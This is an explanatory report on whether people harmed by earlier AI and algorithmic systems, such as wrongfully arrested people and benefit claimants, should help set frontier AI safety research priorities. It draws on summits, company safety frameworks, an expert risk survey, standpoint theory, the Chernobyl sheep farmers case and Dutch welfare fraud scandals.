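# Including people harmed by past AI deployments in setting safety priorities

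## What is being proposed, and who sets AI safety priorities now?

Frontier AI safety is the research, testing and policy meant to prevent serious harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Company staff, academic researchers and government officials decide most of what the field works on. Trade unions, civil-society organisations and some researchers want people harmed by earlier AI systems to have a say as well. They mean people such as benefit claimants wrongly accused by a fraud-detection algorithm, residents of districts that police patrolled more heavily because software predicted crime there, and workers traumatised by moderating violent content for AI companies.

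Robert Williams is one such person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours after face recognition software matched his old driving licence photograph to footage of a shop theft he had nothing to do with.

Giving harmed people a say could mean anything from consulting them to giving them a vote. A developer might ask them what went wrong before it decides what to test. Or they might be voting members of the bodies that award research grants or approve a model's release. Anyone with useful information has a fair claim to be consulted, but giving harmed people a vote takes power away from somebody who now holds it, so it needs a stronger justification.

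### Risks, rankings and kinds of people

Agenda-setting means deciding which risks get research money, tests, staff and rules, and in what order. It involves two tasks that people often confuse. Risk identification is finding out what could go wrong, before anyone estimates how likely or how bad it is. Risk prioritisation is ranking the known risks by likelihood, severity or another standard to allocate effort. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other. Williams can describe firsthand a failure in which officers treated a computer's suggestion as an identification, but nobody can learn from his arrest how often that happens, or whether it deserves more money than research on AI-assisted bioweapons.

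Four groups of people also need distinguishing: harmed people, affected people, the general public and advocates. A harmed person has already suffered a loss from a deployed AI or algorithmic system, or from the work of building one. Suppose a city uses an algorithm to choose which benefit applications to investigate for fraud. An honest applicant is harmed if the algorithm flags them (a false positive) and investigators then put them through months of checks. Every applicant whose file the algorithm scores is an affected person, including the many who never notice. The general public pays for the system and elects the council that bought it. A welfare-rights lawyer who argues the claimants' case is an advocate, and usually knows their situation from studying it and knowing claimants rather than from lived experience, which is knowledge gained by going through something.

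Organisations easily treat one of these groups as if it were another. A company that surveys a thousand ordinary users has consulted the public but may not have reached anyone with a loss to report, and an institute that invites a digital-rights charity has heard from an advocate, not necessarily from someone who was harmed. Both may be worth doing, but neither tests whether harmed people know something that others do not.

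### Two claims that need different evidence

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), give four reasons for bringing outsiders into safety work. First, knowledge of how a complex system fails is scattered among many people. The lived experience of affected communities may never reach the technical documentation, and outside input brings up edge cases that developers have been known to miss. Second, institutional incentives often conflict with safety, so reviewers with other interests act as a check. Third, as a democratic principle, people affected by AI systems should have a voice in how those systems are developed and overseen, which also fosters legitimacy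 and trust. Fourth, wide participation strengthens public laboratories and independent researchers, and keeps knowledge from concentrating in a few large companies.

Most of the argument about harmed people depends on the claims that involving them improves risk identification and makes decisions more legitimate. François and colleagues made both claims about "collective input" in general, so applying either to harmed people in particular requires a further step. If a careful user survey or a good specialist in welfare law would find the same failures, the claim about risk identification supports using the survey or specialist instead.

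Testing the first claim requires comparing what harmed people reported about a system with what experts had already listed, then checking which of the additional items were real. The experts' list shows which reports are new, and the check keeps false alarms from being counted as discoveries.

A decision is legitimate if it was rightfully made, while perceived legitimacy is whether people accept it as rightfully made. Surveys and experiments can measure acceptance, but who is owed a say is a moral and political question that no measurement can settle. A panel of harmed people might find nothing new and still have had a right to be heard. The process might also win public trust while giving participants no power to change the result, which critics call participation-washing.

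### What developers and governments have put first

Developers have the most direct control over safety priorities because they decide what to test before they release a model. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which name the dangers a company watches for and the point at which it will add safeguards or stop. The companies agreed to set those thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments. The best-known frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Company staff write them and company leaders approve them, sometimes after outside experts comment.

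Companies do much of their prioritising through the entry conditions in these documents. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved its most demanding process for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It defined severe as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. A wrongful arrest does not qualify, and neither would ten thousand wrongful fraud investigations. Companies work on bias and everyday misuse under other policies, which do not carry the same threat of holding back a model.

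Governments became seriously involved in AI safety in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. Civil servants and technical recruits run the institute, under ministers. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the United States renamed its institute and told it to focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. In both countries, a minister's decision, made without any new finding about the relative size of the risks, left the harms most like Williams's even less central to official safety work.

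The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the science for governments and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to François and colleagues, some 75 experts supported the 2024 interim edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and the contributors kept full discretion over the text. Governments nominate people whom officials already know as experts. The report is still broader than the company frameworks. The interim edition covered bias, privacy and labour as well as weapons and loss of control, and its contributors considered the catastrophic scenarios possible, contested, and less likely on the whole than the other risks.

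### The Bletchley letter and the summits that followed

Critics have objected to who is left out of the AI safety summits since the first one, at Bletchley Park. On 30 October 2023, two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated it. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity, objecting that it was closed, that a handful of large technology companies had too much influence over it, and that it focused on speculative dangers while marginalising the communities and workers most affected by AI. Their examples were people fired by an algorithm, people profiled by lenders according to identity or postcode, and people living under predictive policing.

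(This was not the only letter that week. Mozilla and Columbia coordinated another, with more than 1,800 signatures, which argued that openness makes AI safer. It was about who may inspect and modify models, and had much less to say about who had a seat.)

The complaint had some merit, but it combined two issues: what the summit discussed and who was invited. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both civil society organisations, attended Bletchley and could raise present-day harms as advocates. The letter's coordinators were also mostly organisations that speak for workers and citizens, and meeting its demand for their inclusion would not by itself have brought someone like Williams to the summit.

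Later summits broadened their topics more readily than their guest lists. For the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, France expanded the programme to include the future of work and AI in the public interest, and more than 10,000 people answered a public consultation beforehand. The Columbia Convening contributed to the preparations. In its proceedings, François and colleagues wrote that safety discussions focus on direct users and viewers of a system's output and neglect the people systems make decisions about, omitting harms from means-testing algorithms and policing. They also listed ten points at which outsiders could take part, from building datasets and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses) to incident reporting. Nine of these concern how to build, adapt or check a model, and only one, deliberation over company and government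 policy, comes close to deciding which risks should get funding.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, had seven working themes, including one on inclusion and another on safe and trusted AI. Inclusion there mainly meant wider access to AI and its benefits, which matters a great deal to poorer countries but is different from involving harmed people in safety research. Neither this summit nor the one in Paris gave people harmed by AI a standing role in choosing priorities for frontier AI safety research.

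The latest attempt at a common research agenda is the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It grew out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026, and was published in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, from frontier developers, government institutes, universities and civil society. The steering committee included the computer scientists Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Andrew Yao, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Consensus lists contributors by institution and has no category for people who took part because an AI system had harmed them.

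Their agenda nonetheless covers a good deal of harm that has already happened. Alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it includes research on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on chatbots that reinforce vulnerable users' harmful beliefs. The contributors also made "societal resilience", meaning preparation for failures and misuse, a main area of its own because the number of incidents kept growing. Past harm reaches the agenda through incident records and prevalence figures that experts interpret. Advocates of including harmed people therefore have to show what those people would add to this evidence.

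### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The best direct source on how experts set priorities is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), a large survey that asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The 24 risks came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogue that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks.

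For each risk they knew about, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. These five risks came out on top in the first case:

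| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics: a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

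Unfair discrimination, the category closest to most of the harms described so far, fell outside the top five. It was also missing from the five most frequent answers when panellists from all specialisms named the three risks that worried them most, although 100 of the 272 claimed expertise in it. Weapons and cyberattacks led that list with 26.8 per cent. The panel still gave discrimination, like each of the other 23 risks, a more than 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with countermeasures in place.

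The order deserves less weight than it appears to, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and the ranking depends in part on how one compares many moderate harms with a few enormous ones. In money terms, each level of the scale is roughly a hundred times the one below: "substantial" covers losses of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" runs up to $10 billion. Yet averaging the level numbers treats every step as equal. One panellist put 70 per cent on substantial harm from discrimination, 30 per cent on severe harm and nothing on catastrophe, which averages 3.3, not far below the leaders. If one counted expected dollars or deaths instead, catastrophic outcomes would dominate the total. Misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones), to which the panel gave about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, would then overtake false information, and discrimination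 would probably drop.

Saeri and colleagues also asked who is exposed to these risks and who should address them. For nearly all 24 risks, panellists rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", meaning people indirectly affected by AI decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable. They gave affected stakeholders only minimal to moderate responsibility and assigned the most to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One panellist said that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Another wanted an extra category for people who are refused a loan or a job, arguing that they do not use the system and have far more to lose than the bank that does.

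Supporters of the proposal can draw on this, since the people who bear the risk are not the people who manage it. The researchers, however, pointed out that the same split exists in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing harm, and binding standards, enforcement and liability give them reason to do it well. In AI, such mechanisms are new or missing. The researchers' remedy is to make developers bear the cost of harm, which would work without putting harmed people on a committee. But it leaves open which harms the standards should cover, so the question of who sets priorities remains.

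Saeri and colleagues recruited the panel by inviting specialists from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, and approaching others through professional networks. Anyone could also nominate themselves through a public form, but everyone had to pass a screening. Entry required at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job in an AI laboratory, a government agency, a think tank or a university, or at least three substantive research contributions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, mentions risk practitioners from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean institutes, professors and national policymakers.

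Being harmed by an AI system did not qualify anyone to join the panel. Some panellists may have been harmed by one, for example when applying for a loan, but the study's breakdown of the panel covers region, employer, gender and expertise, not past harm. Of the 211 people with a recorded region, 167 were from North America and Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. The panel was made up of professionals, but it was hardly an industry panel, since only nine members worked for frontier AI companies.

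The Singapore agenda, the Delphi study and the Columbia proceedings draw on a fairly small group of people. Stephen Casper, one of three lead writers of the Singapore agenda, also co-wrote the Delphi study. Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, co-wrote the Delphi study and the Columbia proceedings and contributed to the Singapore agenda. Many of the Delphi study's writers also sat on its panel. Such overlap is normal in a young field, but it makes agreement among these documents weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

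### The case for leaving priorities to experts

Many people in frontier safety would see nothing wrong with such a panel. They would argue that money and staff are limited, so a risk should receive attention in proportion to its expected harm, which is its likelihood multiplied by its severity. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, gives much the same advice. Estimating that harm for, say, an AI system that helps design a pathogen requires knowledge of both models and biology. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over generalist forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that generalists lack.

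On this view, harmed people are also an unrepresentative source for ranking safety priorities. They can testify only to harms that have occurred, so an agenda built on their testimony would lean towards the past and away from harms nobody has yet experienced, such as an engineered pandemic made possible by AI. (Whether past failures hold lessons for catastrophic ones is a separate, disputed question.) The harmed people who come forward will also tend to be those with the energy, language and lawyers to do so. And someone who has suffered badly from one failure may understandably rate it above others that would hurt more people.

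This is a serious argument, and estimating probabilities doesn't seem to require votes from people harmed by AI, because being wrongfully arrested does little to prepare someone to forecast cyberattacks.

[Correction: the paragraph just above came out garbled. Delete it and use the text from here on.]

This argument is hard to rebut when the task is estimating probabilities, since being wrongfully arrested does little to prepare someone to forecast cyberattacks. But experts' probability estimates are less reliable than the argument requires. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that their panellists were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than the best generalist forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than their peers. Panellists disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe,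 which a ranking by expected harm depends on. The ranking also changed with the question asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when panellists named their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity.

An expected-harm calculation also needs a list of risks and a scale of severity before anyone can estimate probabilities. Professionals supplied both. François and colleagues conceded that existing lists of AI risks probably overrepresent the outlook of the people who develop the systems. The 314 categories in one list they consulted came from government regulations and the policies of 16 companies. The Delphi researchers asked how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and adapted an existing rubric because the survey needed some answer. Technical training does not settle that question. Someone whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud may know of a failure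 missing from the list, or how much harm the accusation did, even if they have no useful view on the odds of a pandemic.

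## Why might people harmed by AI see risks that experts miss?

The argument that harmed people can add to what experts know has three premises. The first is that being harmed by a system teaches people things that are hard to learn any other way. The second is that incident records, research and advocacy groups, which now inform the people who set priorities, do not pass this knowledge on. The third is that involving harmed people directly would. Any of these could be false on its own. A benefit claimant might know nothing that an auditor could not quickly find out. She might know something valuable that a newspaper has already reported, or something new that engineers cannot use.

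### Standpoint theory

The idea that people at the bottom of a hierarchy can notice what those at the top miss goes back to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who examined the relationship between master and slave from the slave's point of view, and to Karl Marx, who did much the same for industrial workers. In the 1970s, feminist scholars developed this idea into standpoint theory, an account of how social position affects what people know.

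The philosopher Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, started from a gap in scientific method. When several teams repeat an experiment, differences in their results tend to reveal the prejudices on which the teams differ, but not the ones they all share. Suppose everyone who designs welfare software has always had a salary and a fixed address. They can check each other's work for years without asking how the software handles a claimant who missed a letter because she had moved three times.

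Harding's remedy was to start research from the lives of marginalised people and ask what needs explaining from their position. In an example she took from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, the better women did the work of cleaning, cooking and caring, the less men noticed it as work, so male scholars tended to treat it as part of nature. A researcher who started from women's lives would ask why this work falls to women and how that affects the economy and the family.

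She claimed less for the method than its critics often suppose. Marginalised lives, she wrote, provide the problems and research agendas, "not the solutions", which may lie in policymakers' conduct. She also denied that oppressed people have a unique ability to produce knowledge, pointing out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a proletarian. Her view of research agendas supports the proposal, since harmed people would be choosing research questions if they had a say in AI safety priorities. But her point about Hegel weakens the case for including them, because if he could reason from the slave's position, a conscientious engineer might reason from a claimant's without inviting one to take part.

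In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) called standpoint theory's central claim the inversion thesis. It holds that people disadvantaged by a social structure may, for that reason, know some things better than the people it favours. In its modest form, the thesis is that a disadvantaged position gives access to different evidence, and that people who have worked through this evidence critically may do better on particular questions. Wylie called the position itself a "location" and the critical understanding, which takes effort to reach, a "standpoint". She reported that standpoint theorists agree in rejecting the strong form, that being oppressed automatically gives someone better knowledge. She doubted that any of them had ever held it, although Wylie and Sismondo noted in *Standpoint Theory* that critics still attribute it to them.

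Wylie illustrated this with a detective novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche is a black domestic worker whose rich white employers think she is stupid and talk freely in front of her. By emptying their bins, running their errands and talking with other domestic workers, she learns enough to solve a murder that the authorities cannot. The novel is not evidence, since its author chose to make Blanche right. Wylie's real case came from archaeology, where women began to raise neglected questions about gender once they made up more than a fifth of a cohort. Nearly half of those who attended the field's first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism, so their social position seems to have changed the questions even without a political standpoint. But these women were also trained archaeologists, so the nearest equivalent in AI would be a data scientist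 whom an algorithm had once flagged for fraud.

Wylie also set a limit to the thesis, following the philosopher Uma Narayan. Workers in an export factory know in detail how managers get the most out of them, but they may not know why the company moved production there from West Virginia or what would make it move on to Indonesia. Similarly, a claimant knows what the accusing letter said and how the caseworker behaved on the phone, but usually not which data raised her score.

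### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

The best-known case of local knowledge that experts lacked involves sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, thunderstorms brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills there. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on interviews with farmers about what happened next. Scientists and political leaders first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely.

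The promise that restrictions would last three weeks came from a reasonable calculation with one bad assumption. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Anne Nisbet, 2026) reports that lambs excrete caesium quickly enough to halve its concentration every 12 days. The concentration in a lamb would fall from 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, the level officials had found in May, to about 450 in three weeks, well below the limit of 1,000, as long as the lamb ate no more caesium. Scientists assumed that the soil would hold the caesium, as lowland clay does. But upland soil is acid and peaty, so the caesium stayed mobile, the grass kept taking it up, and the sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions ended in June 2012, after 26 years.

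The farmers Wynne interviewed knew why the proposed remedies would fail. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. Hill farms have so little valley grass that the extra lambs would have reduced it "to a desert in days", as one farmer put it, and damaged the following year's breeding. Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, at different strengths on several fenced plots and compared the sheep kept on each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. Nothing in Wynne's interviews suggests that the farmers also spotted the mistake about the soil. Some ecologists told him that they had known how long the contamination would last and had warned the government,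 so officials might have avoided that mistake by listening to different scientists.

The sociologists Collins and Evans argued in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that the farmers were specialists without certificates, so their case doesn't show that ordinary people know things that experts don't. They suggested imagining that a group of London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have a claim to be heard as owners of the sheep, but the farmers would still have all the expertise.

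The farmers had learned about grass and lambs from generations of hill farming, not from the fallout that harmed them. This complicates the case for involving people harmed by AI. Someone who has dealt with a benefits office for 15 years may know it as well as the farmers knew their hills, but someone whom a camera has misidentified once probably has no comparable knowledge of policing.

Still, the farmers learned some things only because they had to live under the controls. They watched scientists decide where to take samples and saw readings vary over short distances. One told Wynne that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed a radiation test one day, but only three failed after the tester tried them again. The tester had to hold the counter against each animal's backside, which was difficult because the sheep moved around. Official statements conveyed none of this uncertainty. People who have gone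 through a fraud investigation or a wrongful arrest can offer similar evidence of how a procedure works in practice.

The farmers' experience also misled some of them. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear site, which had a major fire in 1957 and a long record of secrecy. Government scientists said Sellafield was not the source, citing the ratio of two caesium isotopes, which was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's older material. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers were partly right, but some believed that Chernobyl had nothing to do with it, or that the authorities had long known of the contamination and had been waiting for an accident to blame. Their suspicion was most useful in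 leading them to ask the agriculture ministry for hilltop measurements from before 1986. Officials sent them figures for later years and for the coast. Nisbet confirms that nobody had taken measurements on the hills before 1986.

Relations improved over the years as farmers helped with the monitoring and discussed the results with local scientists they trusted. The farmers and their unions kept asking how long the restrictions would last, yet for two decades the joint discussions favoured keeping the controls. The controls ended after the Food Standards Agency changed how it assessed the risk, estimating the radiation dose to people who ate the lamb instead of relying on a fixed limit for the meat. The estimated dose for the most exposed consumers was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a usual reference level of 1. This fits Harding's account rather well, since the farmers raised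 the question and specialists answered it.

### Why the knowledge may not reach experts

A listener who disbelieves someone for a bad reason misses what that person knows. In the chapter *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses that term for cases in which a listener's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In her example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her boyfriend, Dickie. Dickie's father answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He means it kindly, and may not realise that he is using her sex to silence her. In Fricker's analysis, he wrongs Marge as someone capable of knowing things, and he also fails to learn who killed his son. In an interview with Stephen Law, Fricker described the most severe cases as those in which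 the speaker's word does not register at all.

Listeners can dismiss accurate testimony without malice. They have to judge credibility quickly, and Fricker accepted that they rely on stereotypes, some accurate and some not. People accused of benefit fraud are especially likely to be doubted, because the accusation is itself a reason to doubt their denial. An honest claimant who insists that the computer is wrong says the same thing a dishonest one would. An official who dismisses her may have no prejudice against claimants and be unable to tell the difference. That would not be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, but the information she offered would still be lost.

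Information can also get lost because it isn't in the form experts expect. The Cumbrian farmers passed on their craft by word of mouth, and Wynne argued that scientists did not recognise it as knowledge because it wasn't written down or standardised. AI incident records similarly omit harms that nobody has connected to an AI system. A claimant who does not know that an algorithm selected her cannot report that it did.

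Some harms, however, reach developers without any special arrangement. Shobita Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman observed in *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, a 2024 essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, that reports of false arrests of black people after face recognition errors were becoming routine. Developers who follow the news would already know about that problem. Existing channels seem more likely to miss harms that make poor news stories, such as months of extra paperwork, and harms to people who have no lawyer.

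### How well do outsiders guess what claimants want?

When testimony from claimants is missing, a sympathetic official or advocate might try to imagine their point of view instead. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how well people do this in three online studies with 3,249 participants. The questions concerned a trade-off that governments face when they automate benefits: an AI system may decide sooner than a public servant but wrongly refuse more people.

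In the first study, in February 2022, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, saw 36 versions of this choice. The AI system cut the normal eight-week wait by one to six weeks, but wrongly refused 5 to 30 per cent more applicants than public servants did. For each version, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants answered as they thought non-claimants would, and vice versa.

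The British study was run in September 2022 with 1,462 participants, nearly half of them on Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes. This time the normal wait was four weeks and there were 20 versions. The researchers also offered three pence for every guess that came within five points of the other group's average.

| | US study | UK study |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful refusals that participants accepted for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
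| Claimants' support for AI compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not clearly different from zero) |

In both countries, non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, and in Britain they did so even when they could earn a bonus for accuracy. It is unclear whether the bonus reduced the error, because every British participant who guessed at the other group's answers could earn it, leaving no unpaid group for comparison. The bonus was also small, at three pence. More relevant to the proposal, Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had received other benefits in the past, knew current claimants, or expected to claim soon.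 Many advocates rely on knowing the people affected, and this may be a poor substitute for direct experience.

The last study, with 800 Americans in December 2024, had more mixed results. Participants, half of them claimants, chose between two AI programs in each of 30 pairs. The programs cut a 40-day wait by up to half and raised a 30 per cent rate of wrongful refusal by up to half. Claimants gave wrongful refusals about 9 per cent less weight than non-claimants did, and gave speed only about half as much weight. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both, by 8.2 points for speed and 4.9 for accuracy. Claimants judged non-claimants' view of speed fairly well but underestimated their concern about accuracy by 8.0 points, nearly as large as non-claimants' worst error. Dong and colleagues took this as further evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than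 the reverse. The support is weak, though non-claimants did misjudge claimants in all three studies.

The differences are also modest, at around six points on a hundred-point scale, and the choices were hypothetical. In the Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), Bonnefon warned that neglecting vulnerable groups' perspectives risks unjustified benefit withdrawals and false accusations. That may well be true, but the experiments measured people's preferences and did not test it. Participants were not asked to find faults in a system, so we cannot conclude from the results whether claimants spot risks that experts miss. The researchers also did not select people whom an AI system had harmed, so in this report's terms the claimants were affected people, but not necessarily harmed people.

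The experiments are more relevant to ranking risks than to finding them. The Delphi researchers had to supply their own scale for how serious various harms were, and Dong and colleagues give some reason to think that professionals would misjudge how much a delay or a wrongful refusal matters to a claimant. For the same reason, an engineer who tried to reason from a claimant's position without meeting one would probably get some of it wrong and not know which part. However, a survey of claimants would correct her mistakes without giving any of them a seat on a committee.

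### Would involving harmed people help?

The modest form of standpoint theory requires only that harmed people have some evidence the experts lack. Defenders of the proposal can therefore accept that being wrongly accused of fraud does not make someone an expert on fraud detection, let alone on AI in general. Someone still has to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Collins and Evans argued that only one side needs "interactional expertise", which is enough understanding of the other's field to hold a useful conversation about it. Scientists in Cumbria could have learned from the farmers, or an intermediary such as a Greenpeace scientist could have translated. Researchers let AIDS activists in San Francisco contribute to the design of drug trials only after the activists had learned the language of clinical research.

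Parthasarathy and Katzman described a successful collaboration in Pittsburgh. Residents who suffered from a factory's air pollution could not get officials to act because they lacked the kind of data officials wanted. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University worked with them on a system that combined residents' reports of smells, video of the smokestacks, and readings of wind and air quality. The Environmental Protection Agency agreed to review the factory after seeing the results, and within a year the parent company announced that the factory would close. The residents already knew about the pollution, and the scientists helped them convince others. But this example does not support Parthasarathy and Katzman's broader claim that marginalised communities understand the power imbalances behind AI bias "better than anyone else". That claim is close to the strong form of standpoint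 theory, and Wylie's example of the factory workers is a good reason to doubt it.

A second difficulty is that a vivid experience is a bad guide to how often something happens. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that people who lose trust in one government agency's AI also lose trust in other agencies' AI, whether or not those systems have the same fault. Even if every harmed person had perfect judgement, their accounts alone could not show how common an error is. Suppose an algorithm scores 100,000 applications and wrongly flags 500. Interviews with all 500 people would reveal a great deal about what went wrong, but not the error rate, because the interviewers would have met none of the other 99,500 applicants. The same 500 interviews could come from a system with 1,000 applicants.

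This matters less for identifying risks, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. It makes sense to ask harmed people what happened to them and how, and to use the system's records to work out how often such failures happen.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has raised a different objection, to the habit of applying standpoint theory by deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. He does not dispute the theory itself, and called its main claims "entirely unobjectionable" in the abstract of a talk for CEPPA (2020), a research centre at the University of St Andrews. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalled a freelance journalist who offered him her notes for a story because she had no idea what it was like to be black. The offer was well meant, but it treated him as a representative of people whose lives might be very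 unlike a philosophy professor's.

In the abstract of a later talk, Cooper Union's *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022), Táíwò wrote that the people most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, short of work, or among the 44 per cent of the world's population without internet access. They are excluded long before anyone draws up a list of invitations. Those who remain tend to be the better-off members of the group, and deferring to them gives them influence in the name of people they may not resemble. This is a form of what Táíwò calls elite capture. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), an interview with him, is headlined with a related point, "Oppression Is Not a Prep School". He did concede that deference is a response to "real, morally weighty experiences" of being ignored or silenced, in a line quoted on the website of The Philosopher, which published his essay.

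An AI company that invited a few harmed people to advise it would face this problem. The volunteers would probably have time to spare, speak the company's language and be comfortable in meetings, and staff anxious not to offend them might accept whatever they said. Fricker calls it "credibility excess" when prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker too readily, and polite deference can have much the same effect. The company could reduce the bias by seeking people out. An agency that investigates claimants, for example, has a list of everyone it has investigated, and can draw names from it at random, pay those who take part, and check what they report. An untypical witness may still describe a real fault, but whether she resembled the others on the list would matter much more if she also had a vote on which faults deserve money.

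## What happened when welfare recipients advised on a fraud-detection algorithm?

In late 2021, Amsterdam asked a council of welfare recipients and advocates what it thought of an algorithm that would choose which benefit applications to investigate. The council told the city to drop the project. The city continued for another 20 months, then cancelled the project because officials could not rule out discrimination. The council had put its objections in writing before the city tried the model on recent applications, so readers can check them against the results.

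### What claimants had reported in earlier scandals

The council had good reason to be wary. Dutch parents claim childcare allowance from the tax authority, which stepped up its campaign against fraud in 2013. If a parent had missed a signature or had not paid the full required contribution, the authority could reclaim a whole year's allowance. It also stopped payments to entire groups of parents at childcare organisations it suspected, before investigating each parent.

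According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, some of these parents and their supporters wrote to the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, in December 2013 and June 2014 about how much the parents had to repay. Neither he nor the finance ministry changed the policy, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman documented the harsh treatment of 232 families. A month later Eric Wiebes, a state secretary, told parliament that there was no evidence the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. An official advisory committee found institutional bias in November 2019, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

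The parents knew about the repayments from the start, but could not see how the tax authority's software selected claims for checking. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the software had used nationality in a discriminatory way. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that even the civil servants who reviewed flagged claims were not told why the system had given those claims a high score. However, much of the damage came from the repayment rules and the checks on whole groups, which people had decided on.

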